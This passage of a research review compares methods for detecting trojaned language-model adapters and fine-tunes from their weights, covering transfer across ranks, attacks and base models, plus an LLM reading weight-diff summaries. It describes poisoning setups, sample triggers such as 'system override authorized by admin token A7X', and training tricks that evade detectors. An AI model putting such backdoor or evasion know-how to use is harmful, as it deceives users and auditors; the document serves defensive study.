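| Rank tested | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUC | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
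| 32 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 128 | 98.7% | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 256 | 100% (familiar rank) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 512 | 99.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1,024 | 98.7% | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 96.0% | 0.995 | 0.960 |

PEFTGuard's accuracies are the stronger evidence, because the classifier kept the decision rule it learned at rank 256. Lelle's weight statistic also ordered adapters correctly at new ranks, but its threshold did not carry over. Z-PEFT's results don't show whether its threshold would carry over, because Pitzalis and colleagues set it using the true number of trojaned adapters.

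The trojaned adapters in the table all carry the Manchester United trojan, and every rank except 256 has only 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters. Z-PEFT did worse on an unfamiliar rank when its training set was more varied. Pitzalis and colleagues pooled several tasks, attacks and adapter methods, and again held out the rank-256 adapters for this trojan from training. The AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.9999 when they trained on the other ranks of the same group. Presumably trojans leave different traces in different groups, so a classifier trained on all of them fits this group less well.

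Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also varied the rank for their spectral detector but did not test transfer. The separation score they had used to compare layers was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32.

### From one attack to another

Detectors transfer less well to a new attack than to a new rank. The next table covers rank-256 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, all of which classify news stories. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, RIPPLES adds a rare word, and Syntactic and StyleBkd rewrite the whole text. Each detector was trained on one attack and tested on another.

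| Trained on | Tested on | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUC | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | RIPPLES | 54% | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| InsertSent | Syntactic | 54% | 0.892 | 0.917 |
| InsertSent | StyleBkd | 64% | 0.965 | 0.882 |
| RIPPLES | InsertSent | 50% | 0.670 | 0.903 |
| RIPPLES | Syntactic | 50% | 0.722 | 0.776 |
| RIPPLES | StyleBkd | 50% | 0.662 | 0.894 |
| Syntactic | InsertSent | 61% | 0.845 | 0.880 |
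| Syntactic | RIPPLES | 57% | 0.828 | 0.601 |
| Syntactic | StyleBkd | 95% | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| StyleBkd | InsertSent | 50% | 0.718 | 0.952 |
| StyleBkd | RIPPLES | 50% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| StyleBkd | Syntactic | 50% | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PEFTGuard's accuracy averages 57% but its AUC averages 0.815, so most of the failure comes from the classification threshold. In the six rows with 50% accuracy, the classifier almost certainly labelled every adapter clean. It had already learned to recognise the clean news adapters, which all four attacks share, so the errors must be missed trojans. These tests therefore don't measure false alarms on unfamiliar clean adapters.

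A better threshold would improve some of these results but not others. After training on InsertSent, PEFTGuard ranked StyleBkd adapters almost perfectly. After training on RIPPLES, it ranked about a third of the pairs of clean and trojaned adapters in the wrong order, which no threshold can fix. Transfer also depends on direction. PEFTGuard reached 95% accuracy when trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd, but missed the trojans when the two were swapped, although both attacks rewrite the text.

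Z-PEFT has the higher average AUC, 0.872, and beats PEFTGuard in 8 of the 12 rows. (The comparison that Pitzalis and colleagues print seems to swap the training and test attacks in PEFTGuard's figures. The table above realigns them, which leaves the count at 8 and the averages unchanged.)

### Training on several attacks

Sun and colleagues improved PEFTGuard's transfer with contrastive training and model fusion. Contrastive training teaches the classifier to produce similar internal representations for adapters with the same label and different ones for adapters with different labels. For model fusion, they trained three classifiers on the same data and averaged their parameters. When they trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth, accuracy rose to between 90% and 95%.

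Their breakdown for the Syntactic attack shows where the gain came from.

| Training attacks | Contrastive training | Classifiers averaged | Accuracy on Syntactic | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three others | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three others | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| All three others | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three others | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

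AUC was already above 0.97 in the top two rows, where accuracy was poor. The full recipe improved the ranking slightly and moved the scores to the correct side of the threshold. It also modestly reduced accuracy on the attacks in the training set, to between 93% and 95% for three of the four combinations. The breakdown has no row for three attacks with neither technique, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety alone.

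Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same kind of test with one attack held out and included the PEFTGuard classifier whose training they had stopped after 24 hours.

| Held-out attack | PEFTGuard with both techniques, AUC | PEFTGuard stopped at 24 hours, AUC | Z-PEFT, AUC | Spectral detector, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.946 | 0.822 | 0.926 | 0.445 |
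| Syntactic | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.963 | 0.840 | 0.943 | 0.468 |

They conclude that Z-PEFT beats PEFTGuard on every attack, but this holds only for the PEFTGuard classifier they stopped training early. Sun and colleagues' results for PEFTGuard with the full training recipe are slightly better on average than Z-PEFT's. The two papers may have split the adapters differently, so this small gap is weak evidence that PEFTGuard is more accurate. Z-PEFT clearly needs fewer resources here, but it isn't clearly more accurate. Its accuracies of 89% to 97% in this test also depend on knowing how many adapters were trojaned, whereas PEFTGuard's 90% to 95% do not.

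When Z-PEFT was trained on several attacks and tested on an unfamiliar one, its weakest result came from the pooled training set. Its AUC was between 0.878 and 0.998 with one news attack held out, but 0.635 with the Alpaca group held out. The trojans in that group produce toxic replies to the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the drop to the style of the attack, which differs from that of the Manchester United trojan.

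The clean adapters may also explain the difference. When a news attack is held out, the detector can still learn from the clean news adapters that come with the other three attacks, and it may also have trained on the same attack on movie reviews. The Alpaca group has its own clean adapters, and no other group uses its trigger. The 0.635 may therefore better indicate how Z-PEFT would perform on an adapter from an unknown source, for which both the task and the trojan are likely to be new. Z-PEFT's AUC on Alpaca was 1.000 when the group was in its training set, so, as with AdaLoRA, the adapters did contain a signal it could learn.

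None of these tests changes both the attack and the adapter method, for example by training a detector on LoRA adapters with one trojan and testing it on DoRA adapters with another.

### The retest of the spectral detector

The spectral detector's mean AUC of 0.468 in the table above is close to chance. Its average was also close to chance, at 0.479, when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another. They tested the first version of the detector, which uses five numbers and had classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly on its own benchmark.

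This detector also did badly on PADBench when the training and test attacks were the same. Its AUC on StyleBkd, for instance, was between 0.60 and 0.64 whichever attack it trained on. It had learned little that could transfer, so the low scores are not really evidence of poor transfer. The cause seems to be something about PADBench as a whole, possibly the adapters' rank, which is 256 there and 16 in the detector's own benchmark. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose rank 16 partly because they expected a trojan at higher ranks to blend into the noise of ordinary fine-tuning.

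Their revised version has no published results on PADBench. The benchmark provides only query and value weights, so the revised version could use only 10 of its 20 numbers there.

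## Transfer across base models and architectures

Papers on adapter detectors often report success on several base models, but this can mean either that researchers trained a new detector for each model or that one detector worked on a model it wasn't trained on. An auditor with no labelled adapters for a newly released model needs a detector that works without retraining. Nearly all the published successes come from detectors retrained for each model.

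### A new detector for each base model

Sun and colleagues trained a separate PEFTGuard classifier for each of seven language models. Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT on five of those models, using only the kinds of adapter it had been trained on.

| Base model | PEFTGuard accuracy | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 0.999 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.7% | 0.998 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | not tested |
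| Qwen1.5-7B | 100% | 1.000 |
| ChatGLM-6B-v2 | 99.3% | not tested |
| Flan-T5-XL | 100% | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.3% | 0.991 |

Adapters for quite different models evidently contain a signal that can be used to detect trojans. Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT is not tied to a single model family. That is true of their method for training detectors, but they did not test whether any one trained detector works across model families. Their definition of zero-shot detection allows the architecture to change, but their held-out tests change only the attack, the rank or the adapter method.

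Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of their three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and all three scored 100%. Their method reduces every adapter to 20 numbers, whatever the base model, so the Llama detector could score Gemma adapters without any change. They don't report that test, and their other results suggest the detector would perform poorly. The best single kind of feature was energy concentration for Qwen (average AUC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and spectral entropy for Gemma (0.82). A high value of the same feature could also indicate a trojan in one model and a clean adapter in another, so they counted an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8 when comparing features.

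They also compared 2,104 adapters using five standardised statistics, scoring similarity from −1 to 1. The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. The base model therefore affected these statistics more than the trojan did. Across models, two adapters of the same type (both clean or both poisoned) were still more alike than a clean and a poisoned one, so part of the trojan's effect may be shared. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call the signal "not architecture-invariant" and say that calibration for a new model family requires labelled adapters.

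*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) also trains one detector per base model, because matrix sizes and layer counts differ between base models. It aims to find image-generator adapters trained on child sexual abuse material, and develops its method on adapters with harmless subjects.

### Obstacles to reusing a trained detector

Input size is the most obvious obstacle. PEFTGuard's input for Llama-2-7B is a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and larger matrices, so its block is 80 × 5,120 × 5,120, and a classifier trained on Llama-2-7B cannot take it. Sun and colleagues write that "any variation in input dimensions requires training a new classifier". They also tried shrinking the inputs from different language models to a common size and training one classifier on all of them. They say detection remained strong but give no figures, and they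 leave open whether such a classifier would work on an unknown model.

Attention designs differ too. Llama-2-7B has a separate value head for each of its 32 query heads, while Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which 32 query heads share eight value heads. The value update in Llama-3-8B therefore has only a quarter as many rows as the query update, so Z-PEFT can't add the two together and loses a third of its usual inputs. The number of Z-PEFT features also depends on the number of layers and heads. By the formula given earlier, it is 49,152 for Llama-2-7B, 76,800 for Llama-2-13B and 6,912 for RoBERTa-base.

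Matching dimensions would not be enough for a detector to transfer, because positions in two separately trained models don't correspond. Qwen1.5-7B has the same number of layers and heads as Llama-2-7B, and its attention matrices are the same size. PADBench includes rank-256 LoRA adapters with the Manchester United trojan for both models. One could therefore train PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT on the Llama adapters and run it unchanged on the Qwen ones, which would isolate the effect of the base model. The published transfer tests don't include this experiment.

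Singular values remove part of the problem, since they don't depend on the order of rows and columns. But Z-PEFT still learns a separate coefficient for each head in each layer. The spectral detector always reads layer 21, which is 75% of the way through Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers but 58% of the way through Qwen2.5-3B's 36.

A statistic that ignores position can be computed for any model. Detecting trojans with it still requires a baseline for normal updates, which differ in size and shape from one base model to the next. Two studies have applied such simple statistics to new architectures.

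### The final-layer signature in code models

Fields and colleagues found that a trojan tends to raise the average weight of its target class in the last layer of an image classifier. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in trojaned versions of nine pretrained code models. The tasks were to flag vulnerable code and to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or a harmless extra statement, such as a check that always passes. On the second task, the trojans worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs.

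Hussain and colleagues plotted the distribution of final-layer weights for each class and saw no shift in the target class of any model. They then trained new versions with all the pretrained weights frozen, so that the trojan could only be in the final layer. In four of these, the trojan worked on more than 60% of triggered inputs, and the plots still showed no major shift.

They suggest that large models spread a trojan over many weights and that code triggers are subtler than image filters, so learning them takes smaller weight changes. The frozen models are evidence against the first explanation, because their trojans had no other layers to spread into. A third possible explanation is that the original argument assumes the features entering the last layer are never negative, but in these code models they can be. If a triggered example has the features (2, −2), training adds a multiple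 of (2, −2) to the target row, which doesn't change the row's average.

The study concludes that detecting trojans in such models from weights alone is hard, but it tested only one signature, by visual inspection of plots. The later results on adapters show that a trained classifier can find trojans in language-model weights, at least when the adapters come from a source it was trained on.

### One statistic on three base models

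Lelle's May 2026 study comes closer to a transfer test for adapters because it applies the same weight statistics to three base models. The adapters are the prompt-injection classifiers with the RFC trigger. They change seven matrices in every layer: the four attention projections and the feed-forward block's gate, up and down projections. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers, so each of its adapters contains 196 updates.

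For each update BA with d rows and k columns, Lelle computes

n = ‖BA‖ / √(dk),

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is the typical size of one entry (its root mean square), so a matrix doesn't get a higher value just for having more entries. The score of an adapter is the standard deviation of its 196 values of n. A high score means that fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others.

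The calibration set had four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. The AUC was therefore 1.000, although only about 1% separated the highest clean score from the lowest poisoned one. The statistic worked because poisoning moved the average update sizes of the projections further apart. It increased the gate projections' updates, which were already the largest, by 2.9%, and the value projections' by 0.4%. Measures of how far one singular direction dominates an update, which the spectral detector relies on, scored only 0.52 to 0.64.

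| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of n | AUC, average of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The 7B model belongs to the same family as the 1.5B model and also has 196 updates per adapter, yet the statistic nearly stopped working. The best of Lelle's 19 candidate statistics, the average of n over the feed-forward matrices, had an AUC of 0.697 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. With 15 poisoned examples, the trojan worked on 96% of triggered inputs, but the average score was the same as for clean adapters, so the very weak trojans in some poisoned adapters aren't the main reason for the failure.

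On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the average score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, it raised the score by about a quarter of that standard deviation. The random seed had a larger effect. Poisoned adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), and those trained with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had. Lelle attributes this to the random starting weights, but the same seed also determined the order of the training data and which examples were poisoned, so the experiment doesn't separate the three.

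Lelle suggests comparing adapters with several clean ones for the same base model. Using a separate baseline for each of the 196 updates might help, because it could cancel differences unrelated to the trojan. Subtracting a clean average from the final score would leave the AUC unchanged, because it shifts every adapter's score by the same amount.

On Llama, the spread failed, but four other statistics, including the average of n, each reached an AUC of 1.000. With only three clean and three poisoned adapters, about one of the 19 statistics tested should score perfectly by chance. The average of n is less likely to be a chance result, because it had already scored 0.983 on Qwen 1.5B. However, a threshold set on Llama would flag a typical clean Qwen 1.5B adapter as poisoned. The clean Llama adapters averaged at most 1.79 × 10⁻⁴ and the poisoned ones at least 1.81 × 10⁻⁴, while clean Qwen 1.5B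 adapters averaged about 1.93 × 10⁻⁴.

The base models also learned different trojans from the same poisoned data. Qwen 1.5B reacted to the token "RFC". Llama reacted to "per", the first word of the trigger, and the two Llama adapters with strong trojans let through 84–90% of injections that followed a phrase starting with those letters, such as "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". Lelle proposes that a narrow trigger concentrates the changes in a few matrices, while a broad one increases them in all matrices. This would explain why the spread of the changes across matrices worked for detection on Qwen 1.5B and the average worked on Llama, but it is only a hypothesis because there were so few Llama adapters.

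A further experiment suggests update size is a poor guide to where a trojan is located. Lelle ran one poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the down projections in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, although poisoning had enlarged these projections less than the gate and up projections. Replacing the value projections never brought the rate below 47%. The statistic therefore measures a side effect of poisoning, and there is little reason to expect the same side effect in every base model.

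### Ranks and the α/r factor

On Qwen 1.5B, Lelle's rank-16 threshold of 10.52 × 10⁻⁵ was too high for rank-8 adapters and too low for rank-32 ones, but the ordering held at every rank.

A possible cause is the constant α/r. LoRA's effective update is (α/r)BA, but Lelle's formula uses BA alone. The settings list α as 16, and only the rank changed in this experiment, so α/r should be 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. The last two columns below show the published scores multiplied by this factor. All scores are in units of 10⁻⁵.

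| Rank | Clean, BA | Poisoned, BA | Clean, (α/r)BA | Poisoned, (α/r)BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 15.5–16.3 | 16.6–17.1 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 6.3–6.4 | 6.5–6.7 |

Restoring the α/r factor reverses the direction of the failure and makes the mismatch larger. The rank-16 threshold would flag every adapter at rank 8 and none at rank 32, so the missing factor does not explain why the threshold failed. The factor may still have affected the scores indirectly during training, because a smaller α/r means that BA has to grow more to change the model by the same amount, which would push the raw scores up with rank. Training adapters with α equal to the rank would test this, because α/r would then stay at 1.

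An auditor can account for rank, which the adapter's configuration file normally lists, by setting the threshold from clean adapters of the same rank. This doesn't help with the 7B model, where the clean and poisoned scores overlap.

### Behavioural thresholds that carried over

Lelle's behavioural detector, which scores how far the most effective candidate phrase stands out from the average, did better on new base models. Its Qwen 1.5B threshold of 0.025 correctly classified all 11 adapters tested on two other models. On the 7B model, the clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85. On Llama, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three poisoned ones scored between 0.17 and 0.60.

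The score probably carries over because it is a difference between success rates, which mean the same thing in any model, whereas the normal size of an update varies between models. But these tests included only two clean adapters, too few to establish a false alarm rate. A later experiment used a longer list of phrases and a new trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". In that experiment, a clean adapter for Qwen 1.5B itself scored 0.031, above the threshold. Without phrases related to the trigger on the list, the three poisoned adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031 and the clean one 0.029, so the detector no longer separated them. On Llama, the list happened to include many phrases beginning with "per".

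Detectors that run the model can also fail to transfer. *ArcGen* (2025) finds that detectors that train a classifier on image models' responses to chosen inputs do much worse on architectures absent from their training set. An unfamiliar architecture's responses look different even without a trojan. *ArcGen* adds a layer that aligns the responses of different architectures before classification. Weight-based detectors need a similar way to align parameters across architectures.

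### Representations for networks of any size

Research on networks that take other networks' weights as input has begun to address this. Representing a network as a graph lets one model accept inputs of any size, but accepting a larger network doesn't ensure a sensible answer. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan et al., 2026) notes that earlier graph models had only limited success even on networks slightly wider than those they were trained on.

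Their remedy relies on the fact that networks of different widths can compute the same function. The small network from the permutation example had output weights [1 5] and gave 16 for the input (1, 1). If one copies each hidden unit and halves its outgoing weight, the output weights become [0.5 0.5 2.5 2.5], the hidden units give 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the output is still 16. But the average output weight drops from 3 to 1.5, so a detector that used it would treat the two networks differently. Ma and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of inputs to its unit, which turns the two lists into [2 10] and [2 2 10 10], both with an average of 6. They also replace sums over units with averages, because a sum would still double when the units are copied.

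Real networks of different widths are not exact copies of each other, so a second version of the method also aims to give similar answers for networks that compute similar functions. It worked on networks up to 42 times as wide as those it was trained on. This could help auditors, who could train a detector on small models that need little compute and apply it to large ones. But the best results came from networks whose starting weights and learning rates were scaled with width according to a rule called μP, which an auditor cannot control. The experiments cover fully connected and convolutional networks, and Ma and colleagues leave differences in depth to future work.

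*CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) also handles differences in depth, which it does to compress networks. Its model joins a trained network and a smaller untrained one in a single graph and predicts better starting weights for the smaller one. It pairs layers by relative depth, so the first layer of a five-layer network is linked to the first two layers of a ten-layer one. A single model compressed image classifiers of several architectures into one common architecture, and it worked on architectures it was not trained on.

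Neither paper is about trojan detection. Compressing every suspect model into one common architecture would give a detector inputs of a fixed size. But the smaller network learns to match the larger one on ordinary data, so a trojan that affects only triggered inputs might not survive the conversion.

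## Adapters compared with full fine-tunes

A LoRA adapter and a full fine-tune trained on the same base model and the same poisoned examples may produce models that behave alike but whose weights have changed in different ways. An auditor can put both changes in the same form by computing the effective update ΔW, as *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) does. The resulting matrices have the same dimensions, but their contents can still give a detector very different inputs.

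### Concentrated and spread-out updates

A rank-r LoRA update has at most r non-zero singular values in each matrix, and it is exactly zero in every matrix the adapter doesn't cover. A full fine-tune has neither restriction. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the two in reinforcement-learning post-training. LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, and it left the embedding and output layers identical to the base, while full fine-tuning changed both.

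Even updates with the same Frobenius norm can have different singular values. An update whose only nonzero singular value is 4 has the same norm as one with 400 singular values of 0.2, but its largest singular value is 20 times as large.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the effect of this difference on the fine-tuned matrix W′ itself. They call a singular vector y of W′ an intruder dimension if

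max |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε,

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the base matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder is thus a direction that resembles none of the original ones. This is possible even though the original directions span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues checked the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix in fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama models. The LoRA models had many intruders, while the full fine-tunes had almost none even with ε as high as 0.6 to 0.9. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions the base model already had. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in LoRA models trained for several language-understanding tasks.

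Training settings, as well as the format, affect whether a model has intruders. A rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics had none when α was twice the rank, but adapters of every rank had them when α was fixed at 8. AdaLoRA models also had them, so a lack of intruders probably doesn't explain why detectors gave AdaLoRA adapters reversed scores.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) predict when an intruder appears. From the singular values of a base matrix they compute a critical strength θ, and they expect an intruder once the update's strongest direction exceeds it:

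(α/r) · σ₁(BA) > θ.

The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of the scanned matrices. Among rank-256 adapters trained with one recipe, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from 0% for OLMo-2 to 91% for Mistral. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced its share to 27%. In full fine-tunes, the update was spread over roughly 385 directions for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B, and its strongest new direction typically had less than 1% of the critical strength.

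None of these experiments involved trojans. Clean adapters have intruders, so finding one is not evidence of an attack. Researchers have studied intruders mainly because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that they make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. That link has exceptions, since in *Beyond LoRA* (2026) a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa model had among the fewest intruders but generalised worst.

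The results matter for a detector that uses singular values. In a rank-16 update, the largest singular value's share of the total (the concentration) is at least 1/16, or 0.0625, and the spectral entropy is at most log 16, or 2.77. An update with 385 equally strong directions has a concentration of 0.0026 and an entropy of 5.95. A detector calibrated on rank-16 adapters would therefore receive values that no such adapter could have, whether or not the full fine-tune contained a trojan.

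### The missing transfer test

No published study appears to have trained a trojan classifier on adapters and tested it on full fine-tunes, or the reverse. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained and tested their spectral detector only on adapters. Sun and colleagues did the same with PEFTGuard, as did Pitzalis and colleagues with Z-PEFT.

PEFTGuard would be easy to test on full fine-tunes because it accepts updates of any rank. A classifier trained on Llama-2-7B adapters could take the query and value updates from a full fine-tune of that model. The test still needs a set of clean and trojaned full fine-tunes trained on the same data as the adapters. A full-sized model file may not be a full fine-tune, since it could be the base model with an adapter merged into it.

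A November 2026 study comes closest to such a test. It takes a method designed on full fine-tunes and applies it to adapters, though it does not use a trained trojan classifier.

### Turning a weight change into a page of text

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a team that trusts a base model, receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and has a brief describing what the fine-tuning should change. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small model with 18 layers, to write code for web requests. The main trojan redirects those requests when a prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", so code that should contact billing.northwind.test contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead.

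A script compares the two sets of weights and writes one page with two tables of 40 rows. Both tables use the model's output matrix E, which has one row for each of the 262,144 vocabulary tokens. Each layer adds a vector to a running internal state, and E turns the final state into a score for every token. The script applies E (after a scaling step) to parts of the weight change to find the tokens each part affects most.

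The first table covers the main directions of the update.

1. In each layer, the script takes ΔW for the matrices that write to the internal state: the attention output projection, the combined output-value matrix of each attention head, and the output projection of the feed-forward block, or MLP.
2. It keeps the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix and the changes to 32 individual MLP neurons, which makes 2,304 directions in the whole model.
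3. It scores every token against each direction u by computing Eu, and expresses the result in standard deviations from the average token. The absolute value is the token's alignment with that direction.
4. It lists the tokens with high alignment, giving preference to those that are rare in clean answers and absent from the results for 30 clean fine-tunes.

The word "invalid" came first on one trojaned model's page. But this table cannot show whether the update makes "invalid" more or less likely, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. In three models that Bulut examined, the directions also accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the MLP update in a typical layer.

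The second table covers the whole change to the last MLP. Nothing but a normalisation step comes between this block and E, so the script can score its output directly. It takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks. For each token a with embedding e_a, it computes

d(a) = MLP_new(e_a) − MLP_base(e_a)

and lists the five tokens with the highest scores in E·d(a). The sign now has a meaning, since a positive score means that the update pushes a token up. For the token "test", which ends every host name in the tasks, the update pushed up "invalid" and four other forms of the same word.

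| Table | Token | Entry | Alignment | Clean fine-tunes with the same entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | invalid | Stands out in 20 directions, layers 11–17 | 7.8 | 0 of 30 |
| Directions | A punctuation token | Stands out in 2 directions, layers 16–17 | 7.3 | 5 of 30 |
| Answer tokens | test | Update most raises "invalid" | 9.0 | 0 of 22 |
| Answer tokens | , (comma) | Update most raises "<=" | 5.5 | 0 of 22 |

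The script also measures how far each row of the second table departs from the clean fine-tunes. The "test" row scored 9.9, but the top rows of clean fine-tunes scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so the trojan could not have been identified from the score alone. It is identifiable because the word "invalid" appears where a host name should end in "test". The trigger phrase can't appear as a condition anywhere on the page, because the script only evaluates single tokens.

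A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page with the brief and the six tasks. It described any suspicious change and gave a probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted a probability above 50% as a flag.

### Results on full fine-tunes

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 trojaned full fine-tunes and correctly described the redirect in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. It detected more trojaned models when poisoned examples made up more of the training data, flagging 15 of 16 at 22%, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%.

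Bulut tested whether GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when those rows were removed, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed instead. It flagged only one when the brief permitted the redirect, so its verdicts also depended on the purpose of the update.

Bulut included clean models trained on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses because the tasks asked for them. The adapter benchmarks lack this kind of control. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 320 models in one such group and 3 of 320 in another. However, only 2 of the 736 pages for models of this kind listed any form of "invalid", so the control hardly tests whether the language model can tell a harmless word from a trojan. It does show that the script seldom picks up words merely because they were in the training data.

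The language model may not be necessary once the weight change has been put into a readable form. Bulut wrote a simple script that looks for a new word at a host or path token and compares its score with a threshold. It also flagged 40 of the 47 trojaned models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests that included different briefs, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script, and the difference was not statistically significant.

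Both readers did worse on changes that don't replace a whole word in a predictable place.

| Trojan | Flagged by GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One character changed in the host name | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

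Bulut also asked another language model to propose trojans. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 harmful models built from these proposals. Sixteen models are too few for a firm conclusion, but this result gives no evidence that the method generalises.

### Why the same method failed on adapters

GPT-6 Astra flagged 0 of 48 LoRA adapters with the .invalid redirect. The trojans worked, and every adapter had produced the redirect on at least 95% of triggered prompts in testing. GPT-6 Astra missed them because the page contained little information. Half the adapters changed all four attention projections at rank 8, and the other half changed only the query and value projections at rank 16. None changed an MLP, so d(a) was zero for every token and the second table was empty.

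That left the table of directions, which listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, all of rank 8. The limit of 16 directions per matrix can't explain this, because these adapters' changes to the attention matrices in the table have rank 16 at most, so the script kept every direction. Perhaps the word was spread over several directions and stood out in none of them. Or the adapters may have changed what attention passed on, and the frozen MLPs in later layers turned it into "invalid". Bulut's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

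Adapters that include the MLPs might give a different result. Lelle traced a trojan in such an adapter mainly to MLPs in the middle and later layers, but Bulut didn't test any. Attention updates can still carry a usable signal despite this failure, since PEFTGuard detects trojans from query and value updates when trained on labelled adapters. Bulut limits the conclusion to "one page and two LoRA configurations".

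Comparing the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models revealed most of the trojans that the weight page did not. Each model processes the six example tasks together with their reference answers, which takes 12 passes in all. A script then lists the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the base model at some point in the answers. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but the trojan still affects the probabilities slightly. Where an answer continues with "test", the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does.

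| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Trojaned LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on adapters could not. An attacker might be able to stop the leak, though. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) penalised trojaned models during training for giving the trojan's words any probability on clean inputs. This easily defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activations, but not those that read weights. Shuffling the hidden units, or training only the layers that read from the internal state, defeated the methods that read weights but not the others.

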